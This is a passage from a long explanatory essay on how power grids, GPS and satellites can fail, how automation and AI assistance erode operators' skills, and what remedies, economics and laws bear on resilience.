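The restart also needs communications, because control room operators have to talk to power stations and operate switches at hundreds of substations, most of them unstaffed. The batteries at substations and telephone exchanges typically last only hours. If the restart takes longer than that, crews have to drive out and work the switches by hand, possibly without mobile phones. Fuel can also run short. Some gas pipelines use electric compressors, and during the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts to gas facilities reduced the supply to power stations that were already struggling. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this kind of mutual dependence, which makes a restart harder the longer it takes.

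Restarting a grid depends on the equipment still working. In 2003 and 2025 it mostly did, because the relays that spread the blackouts also disconnected the machinery before it could burn out. Large transformers would be the hardest part to replace. Manufacturers build them to order, often to a design that fits only one site, and some weigh hundreds of tonnes. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the American president, reported in 2024 that large transformers took 80 to 210 weeks to arrive (about one and a half to four years). Utilities keep and share some spares, so they can manage the loss of one transformer, but no restart plan could make up for losing dozens at once.

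### Could a whole continent go dark?

Most evidence suggests that a continent-wide collapse is unlikely. North America has several separate grids, including one for the east, one for the west and one for most of Texas. The links between them convert the power to direct current and back, so a fall in frequency in one grid does not spread to the others.

Cascades also tend to stop within a single grid. According to the Task Force, the 2003 blackout spread no further because the disturbance weakened with distance and the dense, very high-voltage networks to the south absorbed the surges. Some areas broke away with enough generation to supply themselves. One was part of western New York, which engineers then used to help restart the rest. The 2025 collapse ended at the Pyrenees. Relays disconnected Spain from its neighbours, which cut off their help but also protected them. TSCNET's *Expert Panel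 Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* records only brief disturbances in a small area of south-west France.

A disturbance affected the whole continental European grid in November 2006, when operators in Germany switched off a power line over a river to let a ship pass. The grid split into three parts and more than 15 million households lost power, but none of the parts collapsed and engineers restored the supply in about two hours.

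The trend in North America was also good, at least until recently. NERC reported in *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) that transmission outages were becoming shorter and less severe. NERC still sees reasons for concern. In testimony in March, Robb (2026) cited several close calls alongside the strong figures and warned that demand was growing faster than supply.

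These two views are compatible. Distance and dense networks weaken an electrical disturbance as it spreads, and there is good evidence that they will continue to do so, but they don't protect against a flaw that several grids already share, such as the same faulty setting or software in their equipment. Something would still have to trigger that flaw in all the grids at about the same time, which a bad software update might do but a local short circuit is very unlikely to.

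## What depends on satellites, and what would their loss do?

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, shows people where they are on a map. Air traffic controllers also use its signals, and phone companies, stock exchanges and electricity companies use them to keep time. Other satellites carry internet traffic and television, photograph the ground and collect much of the data behind weather forecasts.

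A single event would probably not destroy all of these satellites, because they orbit at very different heights. Starlink's internet satellites and many imaging satellites are in low Earth orbit, below 2,000 km. GPS satellites are at about 20,200 km, and most television satellites are at about 36,000 km.

### How a receiver works out its position and the time

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and continually broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so a delay of 70,000 microseconds means the satellite is about 21,000 km away. An error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

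Three distances would be enough to fix the receiver's position if its own clock were perfect, but a phone contains a cheap quartz clock. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside its three coordinates, and needs signals from at least four satellites. For each one:

measured delay × speed of light = true distance + (receiver's clock error × speed of light)

The clock error is the same in all four equations, so the receiver can solve for it along with the position and get the time to within tens of billionths of a second. Many companies get the time from GPS because a receiver is much cheaper than a good atomic clock.

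Many phone masts alternate between sending and receiving on the same frequency. Neighbouring masts have to switch together, typically within 1.5 microseconds of a common reference, or one mast's transmission drowns out the phone signals another is receiving. Financial firms timestamp trades so that regulators can reconstruct their order, and European rules allow the fastest traders an error of up to 100 microseconds. Grid companies compare simultaneous measurements of the alternating current at distant substations, which helps them detect dangerous swings like those that preceded the Spanish blackout.

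### The 13-microsecond error of January 2016

On 26 January 2016, GPS operators retired the system's oldest satellite, SVN 23. Divis (2016), in *GPS Glitch Caused Outages, Fueled Arguments for Backup*, traced a 13-microsecond error in the broadcast time to a fault in ground software uploaded that day. The problem lasted a little over five hours, according to a US Air Force statement in slides by the timing company Chronos Technology (2016).

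Navigation carried on as normal. *2016 UTC offset anomaly impact* (2016) explains that receivers calculate positions using GPS Time, an internal timescale separate from UTC, the basis of legal time. The satellites also broadcast a correction for converting one into the other, and only this correction was wrong. Receivers don't use it to calculate position, so the estimate by a physicist quoted in iTnews' *Satellite failure caused global GPS timing anomaly*, that 13 microseconds could mean an error of almost 4 km, did not apply. It would be right for a mistake in the measured delay.

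Several of Chronos's telecoms customers had 12 hours of system errors, and people also blamed the fault for disturbances to BBC radio, as Baraniuk (2016), in *GPS Error Caused '12 hours of problems' for Companies*, reported. One company logged nearly 2,500 alarms, according to the trade magazine GPS World. Its account also describes engineers who thought the error had cleared and forced their equipment to follow GPS again, only for the same sites and dozens of others to lose confidence in the signal. RNT Foundation's *US Govt* quotes an engineer who found that the fault had affected many receivers in the power industry. (The foundation campaigns for backups to GPS, and Chronos sells timing equipment.)

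I know of no blackout or collapse of a national phone network traced to the 13-microsecond error. The error was nearly nine times what a mast can tolerate if it sends and receives on the same frequency, but many networks in 2016 used separate frequencies and needed only a steady timing signal, not the exact time. On a 50-hertz power grid, the error amounts to about a quarter of one degree of the cycle, which would distort measurements slightly. Much of the equipment also detected the fault and switched to its own clock.

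Having some thirty satellites did not help, because the ground system sent the same bad correction to many of them, much as CrowdStrike sent the same faulty file to many computers.

### A solar storm in the planting season

In May 2024, the strongest solar storm in about two decades disrupted the GPS guidance that many farmers use to steer tractors to within a few centimetres. A fixed station at a known location measures the error in the GPS signals and sends a correction to the tractor. This works as long as the signals reaching the station and the tractor have passed through similar conditions. The storm made the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged gas high in the atmosphere, so uneven that the station's correction was no longer accurate for a tractor some kilometres away.

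Some American farmers stopped planting during their busiest season. A John Deere dealer warned others that their equipment might later be guided to the wrong place for rows planted during the storm, so a day or two of position errors could cause trouble until harvest. Farmers can still steer by eye, although some modern planters lack the mechanical arms that used to mark the next row.

### Jamming and spoofing

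A GPS signal reaches the ground with less than a millionth of a billionth of a watt, so a small transmitter nearby can drown it out, which is called jamming. Spoofing means broadcasting false signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position or time. Both have become common around the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, found that GPS signal losses affecting aircraft rose by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 by August. At sea, the analytics company Windward counted roughly 970 affected ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

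Airliners carry motion sensors that track their position without an outside signal, and many airports have radio beacons, so losing GPS is usually manageable. But in spring 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for about a month because the airport's approaches then depended on GPS. Spoofing can be worse than jamming, since the crew may not know anything is wrong. It has also set off false warnings that an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Pilots who hear enough of these may hesitate over a real one, as the operators at Three Mile Island dismissed a genuine pressure spike on a day of faulty readings.

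### What would an outage cost?

The usual estimate is that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research firm RTI International for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimated the damage an unexpected 30-day outage would do to ten industries, including telecommunications, farming, shipping and finance. It drew on nearly 200 experts, surveys of surveyors and smartphone users, economic models and national statistics. GPS World notes that the study assumed other countries' navigation satellites would be disrupted too.

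A month's outage would cost about $30 billion. According to ExecutiveGov (2019), it would cost 50 per cent more in April and May because farmers are planting then, and maritime losses would be around $10 billion.

The ten industries do not include aviation, and the study concentrates on the private sector, so it largely omits the cost to government and the armed forces. A daily average also doesn't show how the damage would grow. O'Connor and colleagues drew on expert opinion about how well mobile networks would function over the 30 days. Masts with good clocks of their own would probably be little affected on the first day, but a network could have serious problems weeks later.

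The same study, summarised in the Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS*, credited GPS with $1.4 trillion in American economic benefits since the 1980s. The RNT Foundation objected in its *RNTF Commentary* that this counted only the advantage of GPS over technologies that people would otherwise have improved, such as the older radio system Loran, and found this hard to reconcile with calling GPS transformative. I don't think there is a contradiction. Without GPS, engineers would have spent forty years developing something else. Once GPS was free, they had little reason to do so, and a sudden outage now would leave many users without that alternative.

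Newer estimates are scarce. *The Economic Benefits of Global Positioning Systems (GPS)* (O'Connor, 2025) covers the same years and draws on the same pool of experts. In 2023 the consultancy London Economics estimated for the British government that losing satellite navigation for seven days would cost Britain about £7.6 billion, which is over £1 billion a day for a much smaller economy. Much of the gap is probably due to the British estimate's inclusion of emergency services and road traffic, which contributed heavily to its total. Either figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

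### Could a solar storm disable the satellites themselves?

During the solar storm of May 2024, the GPS satellites kept working, and the problems arose mostly in the atmosphere below them. A storm can also damage satellites' electronics with charged particles, and it heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites in low orbits. In February 2022, a fairly weak storm brought down 38 Starlink satellites that SpaceX had just launched into a very low orbit.

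Drag also makes satellites hard to track. During the Halloween storm of 2003, operators lost track of their spacecraft for days, according to *'Crash Clock' reveals how soon satellite collisions would occur*. Only a few hundred working satellites were in orbit then, and none collided. Orbit was more crowded by the time of the May 2024 storm. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred during the storm's three days, which made their positions even harder to predict. In such conditions, estimated positions can easily be off by several kilometres.

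The 1859 solar storm known as the Carrington Event was at least twice as intense as the 2024 storm. Some satellites would probably survive a repeat, since they differ in design, shielding and orbit. I expect it would cause days of unreliable GPS, the permanent loss of some satellites, and a period when nobody could steer satellites in low orbits around one another with much confidence. It could also damage power grids.

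### How soon would satellites collide?

Thiele and colleagues invented the CRASH Clock (Collision Realization And Significant Harm), a measure of the average time until a possible collision in low orbit if every satellite stopped manoeuvring.

The calculation treats satellites like molecules in a gas. The Starlink layer is densest around 550 km up, where it contains about two satellites for every 10 million cubic kilometres, or roughly 3,600 in a shell 30 km thick. Satellites there pass one another at about 10 km a second. Thiele and colleagues count any approach within 10 metres as a possible collision, which gives each satellite a target area of about 300 square metres. Each satellite therefore sweeps through about 260 cubic kilometres a day relative to the others, and has roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of coming within 10 metres of one of them. Multiplying that chance by 3,600, then halving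 the result to avoid counting each pair twice, gives about 0.09 possible collisions a day, or one every 11 days in that shell alone. Doubling the number of satellites would quadruple the rate.

For all objects in low orbit, including debris and old rockets, the CRASH Clock fell from 164 days in January 2018 to 5.5 days in June 2025. The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* (2026) put it at 3.0 days on 20 March 2026, and Thiele and colleagues give 2.5 days for 4 May 2026. The Conversation (2026) reports that companies and governments are launching about 100 satellites a week.

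If collisions happen at random, the chance of at least one within a time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the Clock's value. For a three-day loss of control, the chance of a collision was about 2 per cent in 2018 and is about 70 per cent at the May 2026 value.

An early press report, *Crash clock says satellites in orbit are three days from disaster* (O'Callaghan, 2025), gave the first published value for 2025, which was 2.8 days. The researchers later corrected it to 5.5 days, so the fall from 5.5 to 2.5 days is a real change.

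The number depends heavily on how close two objects must come to count as colliding. Thiele and colleagues chose 10 metres partly because a Starlink satellite's solar panels can make it about 29 metres long. With distances of 4.8 metres between satellites and 2.4 metres between a satellite and debris, the June 2025 value rises from 5.5 days to 23. In Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions*, Aaron Rosengren, an engineer who was not involved in the work, said that "the exact number matters less than the trend". With the shorter distances, the value still falls, from 701 days in 2018 to 23 in June 2025.

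Satellites in a constellation also don't move at random, because their owners space them out. Thiele and colleagues checked the effect of this spacing by simulating actual orbits, and the rate of close approaches agreed with the gas formula to within a factor of two. Their simulations left out atmospheric drag, which would gradually disturb the spacing.

The assumption that every satellite stops at once is harder to defend, since no storm has caused this. A software failure may be a more likely cause, because Starlink accounts for about two-thirds of active satellites and its satellites avoid collisions automatically. In July 2025, a failure in Starlink's internal software cut off its internet service around the world for about two and a half hours, though the satellites did not collide.

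Pultarova (2026) reported in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year. Most were not near misses. According to Scientific American's *The battle for the night sky*, the satellites keep moving until the estimated risk is below one in 30 million, while the industry standard is one in 10,000.

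### Would one collision lead to the rest?

The popular fear is Kessler syndrome, in which debris from one collision causes others until an orbit becomes unusable. Thiele and colleagues note that such a cascade takes decades to centuries, and they compare a major collision to a large oil spill, after which operations continue at higher risk. Hugh Lewis, a space debris expert at the University of Birmingham, calculates that the amount of debris above 550 km would keep growing even if all launches stopped today. The only collision so far between two intact satellites, in 2009, produced more than 2,000 pieces of trackable debris, about half of which are still in orbit.

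The process is slow even in a more extreme case. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) models a one-megaton explosion 500 km above the South Atlantic. X-rays disable about 3 per cent of satellites immediately. Electrons from the radioactive debris then become trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. Satellites pass through them repeatedly, and within a week about 98 per cent have failed. The Clock falls to about four days. Yet the model produces only about 20 collisions in the first two years and 26 in ten, compared with 12 in ten years without the explosion, because drag removes many of the dead satellites.

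In that model, radiation does nearly all the damage. Such an attack would be a disaster for satellite internet, imaging and military communications, and replacements could face radiation and debris for years. The result depends on the assumed tolerance of the electronics, although tripling it delays most of the failures by only days. (One of the authors, Thiele, also created the Clock, so the similar collision rates are not independent confirmation.)

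GPS satellites orbit far above the altitudes in that model, and debris from low orbit would not normally reach them. Collisions therefore threaten internet and imaging satellites much more than they threaten GPS timing. A severe solar storm could disrupt both, but most of the disruption to GPS would end as the ionosphere settled.

### What could replace GPS?

The most widely available alternatives to GPS are Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. Most new smartphones use several constellations, but most airliners still rely on GPS alone. The constellations have separate control centres, which protects users against mistakes like the one in 2016. Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019 and GLONASS for about 11 hours in April 2014, and GPS kept working both times. But all four send weak signals on similar frequencies through the same ionosphere, so a jammer or a solar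 storm can disrupt them together.

Local atomic clocks are immune to jamming once set, but they drift. A clock that runs fast by one part in 100 billion gains 0.86 microseconds a day and would exceed a phone mast's 1.5-microsecond limit in less than two days. A clock ten times as accurate would stay within the limit for about 17 days. Many phone companies have rubidium clocks, which can typically keep time through an outage of a day or so. Caesium clocks can do so for weeks, but they are far too expensive to put at every mast. A clock that automatically adjusts to match GPS can also copy its errors, so it needs a way to reject a bad signal.

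Companies can send time signals through optical fibre instead of by satellite. American government laboratories began testing this over a commercial network in 2014. It worked well, but if the fibre or its power supply failed, engineers would need GPS or another reference to recalibrate the line. Two independent routes would reduce the chance of needing to do so.

eLoran, a modern version of Loran, has the least in common with GPS. Its ground transmitters send powerful signals at a frequency of about 100 kilohertz, which follow the Earth's surface for many hundreds of kilometres and are very hard to jam. It can provide time to within a microsecond and positions to within some tens of metres, so it would suit phone networks and ships better than tractors. Chronos's slides show that a British eLoran signal was unaffected by the 2016 error. The transmitters need electricity, though, so a solar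 storm that damaged the grid could eventually silence them too, once their generators ran out of fuel.

Few countries could switch to eLoran today. The United States closed its Loran network in 2010, and Divis reported that Europe had switched off most of its transmitters less than a month before the 2016 error. China and South Korea have kept or modernised theirs. Britain kept one transmitter for timing, which cannot provide positions by itself, and announced funding for a national eLoran programme in 2025. In 2018, the American Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to set up a ground-based backup for GPS timing within two years, subject to funding from Congress, but did not provide enough money to build one.

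## Could people manage without these systems, and what would help?

Many of the fallbacks in the earlier sections rely on people doing the work themselves. Controllers can space aircraft by time when radar fails, and crews can drive to a substation and operate its switches by hand. But they can only do this if they still know how, and machines now do much of the work that would have taught them.

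### Why people get the hardest moments

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Bainbridge, explains that designers tend to see operators as inefficient and unreliable, so they automate as much as they can. That leaves operators with the tasks designers could not automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a chemical process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, and the process settles quickly. A novice overshoots and then corrects too far, so the process swings around the target. After years of only watching the automation, the experienced operator may handle the controls like a novice, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from clumsy corrections. Emergencies also demand more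 skill than usual, because something is already wrong.

People who run a plant by hand know what it has been doing for the past hour. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no time to do this.

People aren't good at watching machines. In experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working, which FirstEnergy's operators failed to do in Ohio in 2003. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

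Bainbridge raised the concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

People's ability to take over matters less where a process is cheap and simple to shut down, because a machine can also shut it down. If a failure develops within seconds, people are too slow to help, and Bainbridge thought that engineers should either provide a reliable automatic response or, if a failure would be unacceptable, not build the plant. The difficult cases fall in between, such as an aircraft in flight, which someone has to keep stable.

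### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 more than three and a half hours into its flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the speed readings briefly disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode without the usual protection against stalling. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the agency's finding that "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the aircraft.

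An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. A pilot recovers by lowering the nose. On Air France Flight 447, one co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft fell from cruising altitude into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, AeroSafety World (2012) reported, killing all 228 people on board.

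The speed readings had been wrong for only about a minute. The pilots could have kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were until the readings recovered. The investigators found that neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The stall warning also misled them. When the measured speed became extremely low, the computers rejected the readings the warning relied on, and it went silent. When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, as if the correct action had caused the stall.

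Deficient probes contributed to the crash, as did lack of practice. Airbus and Air France already knew about the deficiencies, and modifications to the aircraft had begun two days earlier. Airliners have become much safer over the decades in which automation spread, so accidents like this one should be weighed against those that automation prevented.

### How much do pilots forget?

In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked more closely at which skills fade. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with varying levels of automation.

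The pilots had largely kept their ability to read instruments and handle the controls, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They did worst when automation was only partly on. When they broke off a landing while following a computer's steering guidance, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions, compared with 2 of 32 when they used only the basic instruments.

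Casner and colleagues saw more frequent and serious problems in thinking tasks than in handling the controls. None of the pilots ever practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer. When tested on it, they missed an assigned altitude on 5 of 32 occasions, by an average of 4,686 feet. The researchers also secretly switched off the warnings for failed instruments and introduced three faults, one of which made every airspeed display wrong.

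The researchers also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. This suggests that people can keep some of their skill by closely following what the automation does, though the study had only 16 volunteers.

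*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger experiment, suggests that handling skills are less secure. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, performed worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The experiment did not follow the same pilots over time, but its results fit Bainbridge's argument well.

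Airlines can let pilots practise flying by hand on ordinary flights. But according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), some pilots avoid doing so because they fear setting off alerts in the systems that monitor their flights.

### Doctors and programmers who use AI

Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

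In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly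 changed. In the same months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original rate. Perhaps AI made up for only part of the lost skill, or a change in patients or workload lowered both rates.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent after it. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards, which was not significantly different from the start.

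Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

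Newcomers, by contrast, may never learn the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial through Anthropic, an AI company. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The groups differed most in finding errors in code, the skill people most need when checking a machine's work. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

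How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four participants who let it write everything finished in about 19.5 minutes and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more motivated may have asked better questions. The quiz also came immediately after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would remember a year later.

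Other experiments have found similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse after the help was removed. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled trials measure learning in small groups, while records of AI use at work cover many people but don't measure what they learn.

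### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Organisations sometimes forget how to make things they once produced. In the 1970s and 1980s, a plant in Tennessee made a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. Production stopped in 1989. About a decade later, the US government decided to refurbish one type of warhead and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Relearning the process contributed to a delay of at least a year and $69 million in extra costs.

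Engineers built a new facility and followed the old process as well as they could, but the material did not always come out right. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the cause was a modern cleaning step that removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. The original process had depended on that impurity. The original workers hadn't known that it mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew would have left this out.

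Sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people cannot fully put into words. In 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on it so heavily that the weapons could in a sense be "uninvented" if a generation of designers retired without successors. Designers they interviewed described how much judgement they needed to interpret computer predictions of an explosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi also cited Harry Collins, who had found that laboratories could not build a new kind of laser from published papers alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had already built one.

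They also pointed out that countries with access to another country's designs still took years to build a bomb. That is weaker evidence, because producing the uranium or plutonium took much of the time. "Uninvented" is also probably too strong a word, since later designers would at least know that a bomb was possible. The Fogbank engineers eventually succeeded, and came to understand the process better than their predecessors had, but they had years to do it, while a city whose water pumps have failed has only days.

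### Ukraine, December 2015

Old skills can be very valuable when they survive. On 23 December 2015, hackers entered the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, using passwords they had stolen months earlier. They opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and disabled the devices that connected control rooms to substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely.

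Technicians drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Everyone had power again within about six hours, although the control centres took months to recover fully and crews had to keep operating some switches manually. A year later, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv, and staff again restored it by hand, in little over an hour.

The Ukrainian companies still had switches that could be worked by hand, and enough staff who knew how to use them to cover the substations. Automation can remove the switches, the skills and the staff. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that experts thought American companies might have recovered more slowly, because many of their systems had no manual backup. The attack also left the heavy equipment undamaged, so Ukraine's quick recovery doesn't show what would happen if hackers destroyed transformers.

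### What would help, and what would it cost?

The most direct lesson from Ukraine is to keep manual controls and practise using them. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but training fast reactions requires an expensive, realistic one. Simulators can't cover faults that nobody has imagined, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses.

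Regular tests without the usual tools would also show who still has the skill. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site and found patterns suggesting that supervised contests without AI favour people who use AI alongside practice rather than in place of it. Competitive programmers are an unusual group, but a water company could apply the same idea by having its operators run the pumps for a morning without the control software. Such exercises take staff time and cause some mistakes. Manual work is also slow, as Britain's air traffic controllers found in 2023 when staff had to type in flight plans, so it can usually keep only essential services going.

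Backups of a different design protect against shared flaws, but they cost more to build and maintain, and they can still have some of the same weaknesses. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students had written separately from the same specification. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have by chance. The programmers had apparently made mistakes on the same difficult cases. A backup that does the job in a completely different way, such as a paper list or a hand-operated valve, is less likely to share a flaw with the software it replaces.

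Spare capacity and stored supplies, such as a water tank on a hill, give people more time when a system fails. The International Energy Agency requires members that are net oil importers to hold reserves equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Stocks tie up money and can spoil or become outdated. People also tend to cut spare capacity, because it looks more wasteful with every year that passes without a crisis.

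Engineers can also design a system to lose function gradually, as power grids do when they cut off some customers to keep supplying the rest. Bainbridge disliked one form of this approach, in which a machine compensates unnoticed for a growing fault until it no longer can, and she argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A system should therefore shed its less important functions first and clearly alert its operators as it does so.

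Engineers can find weaknesses before they lead to an accident by making parts of a system fail on purpose. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly switches off the company's servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. A similar test might have taught AWS how to clear a backlog of expired server leases before it faced one in October 2025. But testing is risky when a system cannot fail safely. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the reactor's pumps in a blackout. It makes sense to start with small parts of a system, keep a way to stop the test, and use exercises or simulators where a real failure could kill people.

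### Why companies buy too little protection

Most companies know about these remedies, but a company that pays for protection gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a water company has a 2 per cent chance each year of a long power cut that stops its pumps. The failure would cost the company £5 million and its customers £200 million. Generators that would prevent it cost £1 million a year but save the company an average of only £100,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy them. The company and its customers together would save an average of £4.1 million a year, far more than the generators cost.

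Economists call the customers' losses an external cost. Wider resilience is also partly a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay and that one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. A stable grid frequency is an example. Each power station that helps to steady it helps every customer, but each owner would prefer the others to pay.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows how far customers' losses can exceed what a software supplier is able to pay. Parametrix, a company that analyses computer outages for insurers, estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies about $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. CrowdStrike's revenue in its previous financial year was about $3 billion. Contracts usually limit what a software supplier has to pay its customers, and even without such limits no company can pay out more than it has.

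Customers could in theory reward reliable suppliers, but they can rarely tell how a company would cope with an event that hasn't happened yet, whereas they can compare prices today. A manager who cuts spare capacity may also have moved to another job before anyone needs it.

Companies spend heavily on protection when the losses would fall on them. The data centres in Virginia had batteries and generators, but in July 2026 they all switched to backup power within seconds, which disturbed the grid for everyone else. More private protection therefore doesn't always make the wider system safer, and someone has to look at the combined effect of these separate measures.

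Governments can pay for resilience themselves, as Finland does. Its National Emergency Supply Agency keeps stocks of grain, fuel and other essentials, and funds them mainly through a levy on energy. Governments can also make companies liable for more of the harm they cause, or require them to take precautions.

### What does the law require?

The European Union has chosen mainly to require precautions. Its 2022 directive on critical entities covers 11 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water, food and space. Each member state had until July 2026 to name the organisations whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services. Those organisations then have nine months to assess their risks and ten to put protective measures in place. They must also report serious incidents within 24 hours. A separate directive covers cybersecurity.

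The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, is more specific. Most firms must test their important computer systems every year, and the most significant must hire people to attack their live systems at least every three years. Firms need plans for leaving a supplier they depend on, and must consider whether they rely too heavily on one that would be hard to replace. In November 2025, European regulators named 19 technology suppliers that they would supervise directly, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This helps because a single bank has little power to inspect Amazon, but regulators can do so on behalf of all banks.

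Both laws focus on what organisations must assess, plan and test, but neither sets a general limit on how long a service may be down. British financial regulators come closer to setting one. Since March 2025, firms have had to show that they can keep disruption to their important services within a maximum tolerable level, though the firms set that level themselves.

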